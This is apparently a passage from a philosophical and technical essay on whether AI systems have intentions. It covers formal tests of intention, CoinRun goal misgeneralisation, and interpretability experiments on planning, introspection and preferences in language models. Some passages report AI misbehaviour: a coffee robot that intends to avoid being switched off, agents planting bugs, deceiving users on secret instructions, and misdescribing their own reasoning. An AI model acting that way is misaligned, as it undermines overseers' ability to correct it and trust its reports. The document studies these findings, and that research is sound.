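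Nobody could write out such a rule position by position, because there are far too many positions. The practical way to state it is that the computer moves to whichever position scores highest, which again describes the computer as having a goal. List grants in a note that someone could raise this objection. A person playing against the computer would also do better to ask what it is trying to achieve than to study its circuits.

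Still, a goal can summarize what a system does without causing it. The intentional stance predicts the behaviour of McCarthy's two noughts and crosses programs equally well, although only one of them compares the results of its moves. If an intention has to be a cause of what an agent does, as the causal theory of action holds, then good predictions are not enough to show that a system has intentions, and we also need to know something about how it works inside.

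### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two stances into a statistical comparison. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. An observer begins with many hypotheses of each kind and watches what the system does. Let M_A be the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, and let M_D be the same average for the device hypotheses. If the observer initially thought the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

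P(agent | behaviour) = M_A / (M_A + M_D)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis is that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong step. Each device hypothesis is that the triangle's next move depends on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. The scores below are negative logarithms of M_D and M_A, so a lower score means a better explanation.

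| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the scores differed by 6.85, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. The indirect route also favoured agency, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle would probably not have got there by simple reactions. A rule such as "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-following triangle's path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

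For random movement, the method gave the device hypotheses a probability of 0.92, although neither kind of hypothesis explained the movement well. This weakness arises because the two probabilities must add up to one, which makes a system that fits neither description look like one or the other.

Whether something looks like an agent or a device also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal, the device explanation scored better, at 64.49 against 92.14 (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to change, the agent score fell to 30.30. If only one goal were allowed, a woman who sets out for the bank and turns back to meet a friend would also look like a device.

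If the device hypotheses include every possible program, some of the "devices" will contain a goal and a planner, and the distinction between devices and agents starts to blur. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this gives agent hypotheses an unfair advantage, because their planning isn't penalised, so the researchers also suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. These adjustments are sensible, but they are choices about how to score the hypotheses, and different choices could give different answers for the same robot.

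Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is relative to an observer. This doesn't by itself refute List's realism, since two detectives can reasonably assign different probabilities to a suspect's guilt even though there is a fact about whether he is guilty. But it means that a high probability of agency is only as reliable as the set of alternatives it was compared with.

### What Bob intended

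Even with good evidence that a system pursues goals, we may not know which results of a particular action it intended. Most actions have many foreseeable results, and a person usually intends only some of them.

A formal test comes from Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which he wrote with Max Kleiman-Weiner. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different accounts of how its actions affect the world, and by a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that outcome been settled anyway. If U stands for expected utility, a for the action and a′ for an alternative, the agent intends to affect a set of outcomes O when

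U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed as a would have made it)

and no smaller part of O is enough to make this true. An agent can also intend to affect a single outcome because it belongs to such a set.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the money has a utility of 10 for him, losing the garage has a utility of −3, and destroying the car has a utility of −1 because he is sorry about it. Lighting the fire then has a total utility of 6, and leaving the garage alone has a utility of 0.

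1. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10. This is better than 6, so he would no longer want to light the fire. He intends to get the money.
2. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth −1. This is worse than 6, so he would still light the fire. He foresees the loss of the car but does not intend it.

Fixing both outcomes would also stop Bob from lighting the fire, but fixing the money alone is enough. The definition requires the smallest set so that it excludes unnecessary outcomes, such as the car.

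If Bob instead hates Alice, and destroying her car is worth 8 to him, lighting the fire is worth 15. If only the money were guaranteed whatever he did, the alternative would be worth 10, and if only the car's destruction were guaranteed, it would be worth 8. He would still light the fire in either case. If both were guaranteed, the alternative would be worth 18 and he would not light it. He therefore intends both to get the money and to destroy the car, but the fire is the same as before, so someone who saw only the fire could not tell which results he intended.

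The result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test depends on which alternatives we compare with the action. In one of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. He takes the first. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If we compare it with the second job, he intends only to impress her. This dependence seems harmless, because why he works at all and why he chose that job are different questions.

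The choice of variables causes more trouble because it can change which outcomes count as intended. Imagine that a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will stop only because it hits a man. If the model includes the collision and the man's death as separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model includes only his death, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him. So to apply the test to a robot, we have to find out how the robot represents its situation rather than choose variables for convenience.

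They also define intending an action itself. The agent must have at least one alternative, and no alternative may have a higher expected utility. They apply the first condition to Davidson's nervous climber. They argue that he had no other option at the moment his grip gave way, so he did not let go intentionally. This gives the right answer only if we already know that the slip was out of his control, which is what a theory of intentional action was supposed to explain.

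The second condition gives the wrong answer about weakness of will if utility means what the agent judges best. It implies that a woman who stays out dancing when she thinks she should be asleep is not dancing intentionally. Her dancing does count as intentional if utility measures whatever moves her most, but then utility no longer represents her judgement.

### Testing a learned agent

Ward and colleagues adapted this approach to systems that learn their policies from data. They wanted to correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result, which picks out the best result the agent thinks possible, whether or not the agent can influence it. For example, a recommender system may get its highest reward when a user falls asleep with a video running. The system can't make the user fall asleep, but under the earlier definition it intends the video to run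 only in that case, and not when it keeps a user awake and watching with addictive clips. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition a system intentionally causes only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If one of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so under this definition it intends each of them. That includes staying switched on, even though the robot has no separate wish to stay on.

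The definition is hard to apply directly because nobody can simply read a learned system's utilities and model of the world from its internal numbers. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition. Experimenters fix an outcome, and if the system then changes what it does, that is evidence that it intended to cause the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system would maximise its expected utility under every such intervention, and would depart from its default behaviour only to gain more utility.

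The behavioural test has been applied to results from CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When Lauro Langosco and his colleagues later put the coin in front of the character, the trained agent still went to the far right. Making the coin easy to get had not changed the agent's behaviour, so by this test it had not been going there to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in different places, went to the coin wherever it was, so by the same test that agent did intend to collect it.

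Before the experimenters moved the coin, the two agents could have looked equally interested in collecting it, and the developers had wanted both to do so. We therefore cannot learn what a trained system is aiming at just by watching it succeed or by asking its developers what they wanted.

Ward and colleagues admit that it is infeasible to test every relevant combination of outcomes. In the first CoinRun case, they showed only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for going to the end. An experimenter who tries to fix one outcome may also change what the system takes its situation to be, or which goal it pursues. They met this problem when they tried the test on the language model GPT-4.

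The test also attributes intention to a thermostat, at least when we apply it loosely. If someone keeps the room at 20 degrees with a wood stove, the thermostat stops turning on the heating, so it seems to have intended to warm the room. Excluding the thermostat because the definition requires a change of policy and its rule stayed the same would also count against the CoinRun agent, whose internal numbers stay the same when someone moves the coin. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that we can better model as rational agents. In practice, we need something like Orseau's comparison before we can rely on the test's results.

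They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action and from intentions for the future. A robot whose wheels locked because of a power failure could pass the test without having stopped on purpose.

### A score for intention

Belief-desire-intention systems, older AI programs that engineers based partly on Bratman's work, store their commitments under the label "intention", where an investigator can look them up. But a programmer can attach that label to any piece of data, so the investigator also needs to check whether the stored item works as a commitment, for instance by ruling out conflicting plans.

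Most learned policies contain no such list. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure that investigators could use after an accident. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. The investigators build a model of the road, the car and the pedestrian, and calculate three probabilities of a collision from a given moment: P for the policy the car actually had, P_min for the policy that would make a collision least likely, and P_max for the policy that would make it most likely. The intention quotient is

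ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The ratio ρ is 0 if the car did as much as possible to avoid a collision and 1 if it did as much as possible to cause one. If the lowest achievable probability of a collision is 0.1, the highest is 0.9 and the car's own policy gives 0.7, then ρ = (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the denominator, here 0.8, the scope of agency. When it is small, the car could hardly have affected the outcome, so the quotient is weak evidence of what the car was aiming at. They therefore give more weight to moments when the scope is larger. If the quotient is 0.75 when the scope is 0.8, and 0.25 when the scope is 0.2, the weighted average is 0.65, whereas a simple average would be 0.5.

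The investigators set thresholds for the average scope and the quotient. They conclude that there is evidence of intention if both are high enough, and evidence against it if the scope is high enough but the quotient is low. Otherwise they examine similar situations, such as one in which the car was going more slowly or the pedestrian was visible earlier, until they can reach a conclusion or have examined the maximum number they chose.

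They also have to decide which policies to compare. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would leave out unreasonably slow cars, such as one that stops when nobody is near. This is sensible, but it affects the score. If removing the most cautious policies raised the minimum from 0.1 to 0.5, the same car would score 0.5 instead of 0.75.

More seriously, the quotient cannot distinguish an intended result from a side effect. Suppose that Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, and that the car is safe if he doesn't light it. Then his quotient for destroying the car is 1, the same as for an arsonist whose only aim is to destroy it. Similarly, a delivery car that saves time by driving far too fast could score highly for collisions even if nothing in its planning favours them. Conversely, a car that was trying to hit someone but was bad at it could get a low score.

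The quotient is useful as evidence of intentional behaviour, which is how Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it. A low score when the car had plenty of control makes it harder to believe that a competent car was trying to cause a crash. A high score gives investigators a reason to ask what other goal the policy might have served, which they could examine with the kind of test Ward and colleagues propose. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), keeps the quotient and the measure of agency and presents them as ways to help determine responsibility after unintended harm.

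### Active inference

Engineers could build systems with separate parts for beliefs and desires instead of inferring these from behaviour. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Active Inference*. Active inference comes from theoretical neurobiology. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to those states given its observations, and its desires are "prior preferences", probabilities that favour some observations over others. It selects the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, a quantity that is lower when an action is likely to lead to preferred observations or reduce the agent's uncertainty.

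A simplified T-shaped maze illustrates this. The agent can go left or right, where it may find cheese or get a shock, or it can go down to a cue first. If it doesn't know where the cheese is, it may do best to visit the cue, because the cue will help it choose. An observer can then explain the detour by looking up what the agent believed and preferred. This explanation is better evidence than a good prediction alone, because the beliefs and preferences are part of the process that selects the action.

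Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it will observe next:

E = max I(A; O)

Here A is the agent's action, O is the observation that follows, I is the information that each gives about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. With three possible actions, the empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if each led to a different observation, and zero if they all led to the same one. The researchers altered the agent's model to produce versions with no agency, intermediate agency and high agency, and report that empowerment distinguishes them.

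Like the scope of agency, empowerment concerns how much difference an agent could make, not what it is trying to do. A machine that pressed one of three buttons at random could have the full 1.58 bits of empowerment without having any aims. A prisoner with very little empowerment can still act intentionally, for example by banging on the door.

Wilson and colleagues also think that autonomy and intentionality, by which they mean acting on one's own beliefs and desires, are more or less interchangeable in describing an action. If so, Premise 1 would be nearly true by definition. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on his own beliefs and desires without governing himself, and a machine with separate beliefs and preferences might do the same.

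### Searle's objection

A critic could accept all these results and still deny that any of the systems intends anything. The best-known reason comes from John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who reads no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. She matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. She does what a computer does when it runs a program, but she doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

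Philosophers who accept this argument often distinguish original from derived intentionality. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people use it that way, whereas the shopper's thought about eggs doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) similarly distinguishes internal from external intentionality. He argues that a system needs internal intentionality to have the beliefs and desires that Davidson's theory requires, and that neither hand-written nor learned AI systems have it. In his view, the intentional stance ascribes only external intentionality.

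If this is right, the robot's record of a pedestrian is like the word on the list. The record represents a pedestrian to the engineers, but the robot has no beliefs about pedestrians and so cannot stop in order to avoid one. The objection would support the strong reading of premise 2, on which no amount of computation can produce an intentional action.

Longin suggests that an AI system's representations come from its developers. This is more plausible when an engineer has labelled a line of code "pedestrian" than when training has produced a pattern that nobody chose. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on who made the representations, because the person in the Chinese room wouldn't understand Chinese however the rulebook was produced.

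Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of what it does. A state of the robot is a belief that a pedestrian is ahead if pedestrians normally cause it, if it combines with the robot's other states to select suitable actions, and so on. On this view, any understanding would belong to the whole system rather than to the person in the room, who is only one part of it. List's account of levels offers a similar defence, since a description of the robot's program doesn't rule out a true description of the robot in terms of beliefs and goals.

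Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in her head, so that she was the whole system, and she would still not understand Chinese. He thought connecting the room to cameras would not help either, since they would only supply more symbols. Functionalists can answer that her memorised rules might support a second set of mental states that she cannot access, though many people find this hard to believe. They can also ask what neurons have that circuits lack. Searle answered that brains have certain causal powers, but he did not identify them, so we cannot use his argument to check whether a particular machine has them.

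I think the Chinese room argument is a good reason not to treat fluent answers as proof of understanding. It is a weaker reason to deny that a robot could ever have an intention, because it relies on our intuition about what the person in the room understands, and it is unclear how well that intuition applies to a system that finds its way around a town.

### Whether intention requires consciousness

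Some philosophers think the room lacks consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be the room. Searle later argued that a state can have original intentionality only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

List prefers to separate agency from consciousness. He defines agency by what an outside observer could in principle discover, and consciousness by the presence of experience from the subject's own point of view. Many philosophers think we can coherently imagine a being that behaves exactly as we do but has no experience. By List's definitions, such a being would have beliefs, desires and intentions. He accepts that people and other complex animals may have both agency and consciousness, but he sees no conceptual need for them to occur together.

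Examples of human action support him only up to a point. The driver who turns left while planning a meeting isn't thinking about his intention to get home, so an intention can guide what someone does without being conscious at the time. But the driver could call his intention to mind. The doctors at Parks's trial thought that a sleepwalker cannot form intentions at all. These cases are compatible with Kelley's view that intentional action requires some conscious access to what one is doing, and they don't show whether a being that was never conscious could intend anything.

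If Kelley is right, we would need to know whether the delivery robot was conscious, as well as whether it passed every functional test, to conclude that it stopped on purpose. More functional tests could not establish whether it was conscious, because List's imagined being without experience would pass them just as we do.

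## What experiments show about intentions in language models

Functional tests can show whether something inside a machine plays the role of an intention, though they may not show whether the machine is conscious. On the causal theory of action, an intention exists before the action and guides it, and a different intention would have led to a different action. Researchers can look for such a state more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can't repeat a person's decision with only the intention removed. With a model, they can run it on a text, alter one part of its internal activity, run it again on the same text and compare the results.

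A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model can use in later layers and at later tokens. A concept such as "rabbit" often corresponds to a recognisable pattern in these numbers. Once researchers have found the pattern, they can weaken it, strengthen it or replace it with another.

### Planning a rhyme

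In 2025, Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it produces one token at a time, did not wait until the end of the line to select a rhyme.

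When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Changing the pattern at any other token in the same poem had no effect on the rhyme. The researchers also inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The words before it could change as well. For example, in a poem about boxes of books, the model wrote about shelves that were "vibrant and green". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model does not always plan or their method missed some of its plans.

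*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for counting a pattern that stands for a later word as a plan. The pattern must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already have a pattern for "Austin", which may later cause it to output "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the pattern probably doesn't meet the second condition.

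Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before producing "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, in more than 80% of cases. It had internal patterns for the coming noun before it produced the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but strengthening the same kind of pattern to five times its usual level made them more likely to get "an" right.

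This planning extends only about a word ahead. When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme in advance, but that rhyme seldom influenced the words leading up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how a model can represent a rhyme in advance without using that representation. They first trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break. It did well on the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. A model that relied on the line-break activations should have switched to the other rhyme.

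Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, switched rhymes in 63% of samples when the researchers made the change at the most effective layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Their rhymes did change when the researchers instead replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so these models apparently kept referring back to that word as they wrote. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, with 20 samples each, and the rate for each pair ranged from 40% to 90%.

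Libet's readiness potential raised a similar problem, because a signal that helps an observer predict a movement may not cause it. All three large models would have seemed to plan their rhymes at the line break if researchers had used only the classifier, but only one does.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports another case in which a change at the line break altered the rhyme. The model normally followed a first line ending in "weep" with a second ending in "keep". When the researchers pushed its activations at the line break away from the "-eep" sound and towards "-ight", the second line ended with the "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Because the experiment used one prompt and a strong push, it shows that the model can use a rhyme stored at the line break, but not how often it normally does.

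### Swapping one plan for another

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found planning in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. By averaging over a thousand prompts, they estimated, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. With these directions, they could read which words the model was disposed to say and swap one for another.

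Suppose h is the model's activations at some layer, v₁ is the direction for "fight" and v₂ the direction for "light". If h contains an amount c₁ of the first and c₂ of the second, the swap is

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

This exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else in the activations as it was.

After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model already represented "fight" at the start of the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced only "fight" with "light" in that representation, the model ended the line with "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which makes this backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

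The same method works on something closer to a decision. The researchers showed the model a record of choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Just before it answered, its activations contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these patterns reversed the answer in both cases. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the suitable one was strongly present in the activations, so the model was not merely echoing the prompt.

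The researchers could also alter something like a belief. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has a pattern for "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing this pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the wrong answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some failures may come from the method, which finds only concepts whose names are a single token.

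### A word the model did not choose

The rhyme experiments concern what a model goes on to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether a model can also tell which of its words it meant to say.

In an experiment from "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models", Jack Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before it could answer, he filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if the model had said it. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models usually replied that it was an accident. He then repeated the conversation but inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations while it was reading the original sentence. The model often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

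Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, he also inserted patterns for unrelated words. The replies changed more when the pattern matched the word he had filled in. Inserting the matching pattern after the word had appeared did not have this effect. The model could still copy out the sentence, which showed that the inserted pattern had not overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it depended on inserting the pattern at a layer slightly more than halfway through the model.

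Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. These models have something a little like that, since their answers depend on their earlier internal activity and not just on the conversation they can read. But when Lindsey inserted the pattern, the model's answer was false, because he had chosen the word and the model's earlier activity played no part in producing it. The model seems to check whether the word matches what it was disposed to say, rather than whether that disposition caused the word.

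Lindsey describes the "intention" in this test as a representation of the model's predicted output. People can predict what they will do without intending it, as when someone feels a sneeze coming. So the test is good evidence that a model can consult one of its own earlier states, but not that this state was an intention.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a concept and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials where he inserted nothing, it never reported an injected thought. He stresses that the model usually failed and that the mechanism could be quite shallow.

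*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, which were highest when the model was in the assistant role that later training gives it.

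How well a model reports on itself also depends on how researchers ask and on how the model was trained. *Latent Introspection* describes a model whose replies denied that a concept had been inserted, although its inner layers carried clear signs of the insertion. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how AI introspection works, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that, after training, a 7-billion-parameter model could name inserted concepts that had not been used in the training.

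Someone can notice that she has something on her mind without knowing what she intends to do. If Lederman and Mahowald are right about how detection works, many of the positive results show only this kind of noticing. Lindsey's test with the inserted word is more informative about intention, because the model's reply depended on which concept he inserted.

### Goals and preferences

A plan to rhyme covers only one line, but a larger goal requires a model to combine several abilities. If the model does poorly, it may lack those abilities or fail to use them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure only the failure to use them. For example, a model that estimates weights well when that is its only task, and packs boxes well when told the weights, should do well when it has to do both. If it packs badly because it skips the estimates, the shortfall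 counts against its goal-directedness, not its ability.

In tests on four main tasks, most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. A model with a low score may still have a goal, since people often pursue goals half-heartedly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with memory and tools so that its outputs change things outside the conversation. The tests varied the agent's surroundings and included tasks with more than one goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with having to reach one goal in order to reach another. It did worse as tasks became harder, and things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to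 the task affected its behaviour. In that respect it somewhat resembled the patient who put on every pair of glasses he saw, though healthy people also get distracted.

A model may reliably pursue the goal in its instructions without favouring that goal over others. Davidson held that an agent who acts for a reason has some attitude in favour of what it does, so it matters whether language models have preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and the choices of more capable models fitted a single scale of value more closely. Critics have found that models' choices depend on how the question is worded.

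People's choices also depend on wording, so a model could have preferences even if rewording a question sometimes changes its choice. But if the model reverses its choice whenever someone rephrases the question, the supposed preference cannot explain much of what it does. Consistent choices would not prove that a model has preferences either, because it could have learned from human writing what people tend to value and answer consistently without favouring anything itself.

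Gurnee and colleagues looked for preferences in a way that depends less on the model's answers. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes where neither is obviously right, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. Where it had a clear preference, they started its reply with the other option and let it continue. The pattern for "BUT" was strongly present in its activations just after the supplied words. The pattern was much weaker when they supplied a false statement, a choice that somebody else would have rejected, or the option the model preferred. It was also much weaker in the base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained further as an assistant.

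This suggests that something inside the trained model distinguishes its own earlier choices from the one imposed on it. But the model did not act on the difference. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had earlier rejected, and in 11% it stopped. When the imposed answer was a factual error or somebody else's wrong choice, it argued for the answer only 3% of the time. If the model has preferences here, they influence what it says less than its knowledge of facts does.

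### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reader who saw only those arguments would have taken them for the model's reasons, although the researchers had supplied the conclusion. Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer that nobody supplied. Lindsey's team at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got this, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers found a different method in its activations. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results.

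According to the team, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned separately how to add. People also give sincere but false explanations, as the tennis player may do after a fast serve. In both cases, a plausible account of a process can come from something other than the process. However, a person who explains why she stopped for the man in the doorway can usually draw on her memory of what she wanted, and it is not clear how often a language model has anything comparable.

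The school method is sometimes a fair description of how a language model does arithmetic. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became dominant at successively later layers, in the order a person would work them out.

Reasoning that a model writes down before it answers may also help produce the answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word patterns at each token from a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words it was about to say. This harmed its answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that writing the steps down reduced the need to hold them internally. So the written steps helped the model reach its answers, though this does not show that they included everything that influenced those answers.

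The same researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 in a way that connected what it would say about a situation with what it did. They interrupted it partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. On a scale where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.

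The researchers then removed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score went back up to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. On a second test, about following secret instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such patterns raised it to 0.23. After this training, the concepts that the model would have used to explain itself also affected how it behaved. This is evidence that a language model's stated reasons can match its actual reasons, but the result took special training.

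### Which parts of the causal theory have support

The experiments best support the claim that a state formed before an output can cause it and shape the steps leading up to it. Planned rhymes in some Claude models do this, and the patterns for "accountant" in Qwen-3 do it to a lesser degree. A planned rhyme also has its effect in a suitable way, unlike the climber's attack of nerves, because it leads the model to write words that make the rhyme fit. The spider experiment also supports the claim that a model has states that do some of what beliefs do, because altering what the model had inferred changed its answer as expected.

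The evidence that these states are commitments is weaker. For Bratman, an intention settles what to do, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had patterns for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which look more like open options than a settled intention. The choice between repeating and switching is closer to a settled intention, since only one strategy was strongly present. But it lasted only until the next token, so it did not have to persist through new considerations, as an intention to see the dentist on Thursday does.

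To guide an action, an agent must also be ready to correct it. These experiments replace the plan, which shows that the output depends on it but not that the model would adjust if something interfered. A better test would be to leave the planned rhyme alone and force an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the model then changed the rest of the line to reach the same rhyme, and stopped doing so when researchers removed the plan, that would be evidence that the plan guides the line as well as starting it.

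The claim that the model wants the result has the least support. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" after a prompt that called for a rhyming couplet, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it favoured rhyming over not rhyming. Given the dispute about preferences, it is unclear whether any of its successors favours one outcome over another the way the woman favours not walking into people. A causal theorist who thinks an intention requires such an attitude can accept the results of all the rhyme experiments and still deny that the model intended to rhyme.

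### Prediction and role-play

Someone who doubts that language models have intentions can explain the results by how developers train the models. A model first learns to predict text, most of which was written by people with intentions. Poets often choose a rhyme before they finish the line, so a model will predict poems better if it represents the upcoming rhyme. On this reading, the pattern for "rabbit" is a prediction of how the line will end.

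Hanna and Ameisen's distinction partly answers this. A weather forecaster's prediction of rain does not create rain clouds, but the pattern for "fight" led the model to write words that made "fight" a suitable ending. Whatever training rewarded, the pattern functions as a plan, and it can be a plan even if it is also a prediction. This does not establish that the model has any stake in the plan's success.

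A stronger version of the sceptical reading is that the model plays a role. Mark Twain had to keep track of Huck's intention to protect Jim in order to write the scene where Huck deceives the two men, but Twain himself was not trying to deceive anyone. Likewise, a language model may represent what a helpful assistant would intend and write what such an assistant would say, without intending any of it. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work that fits this reading, in which models used the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a character in a story or the assistant.

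The researchers' own results complicate this view. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a demon, its internal patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" were often active just before it replied. These patterns were not active when it answered as Claude, or when the base model read the same conversations. In another test, a user said he had taken 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and his pain was gone. While still reading his sentence, the trained model had active patterns for "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the base model had only patterns for words such as "pain" and "feels".

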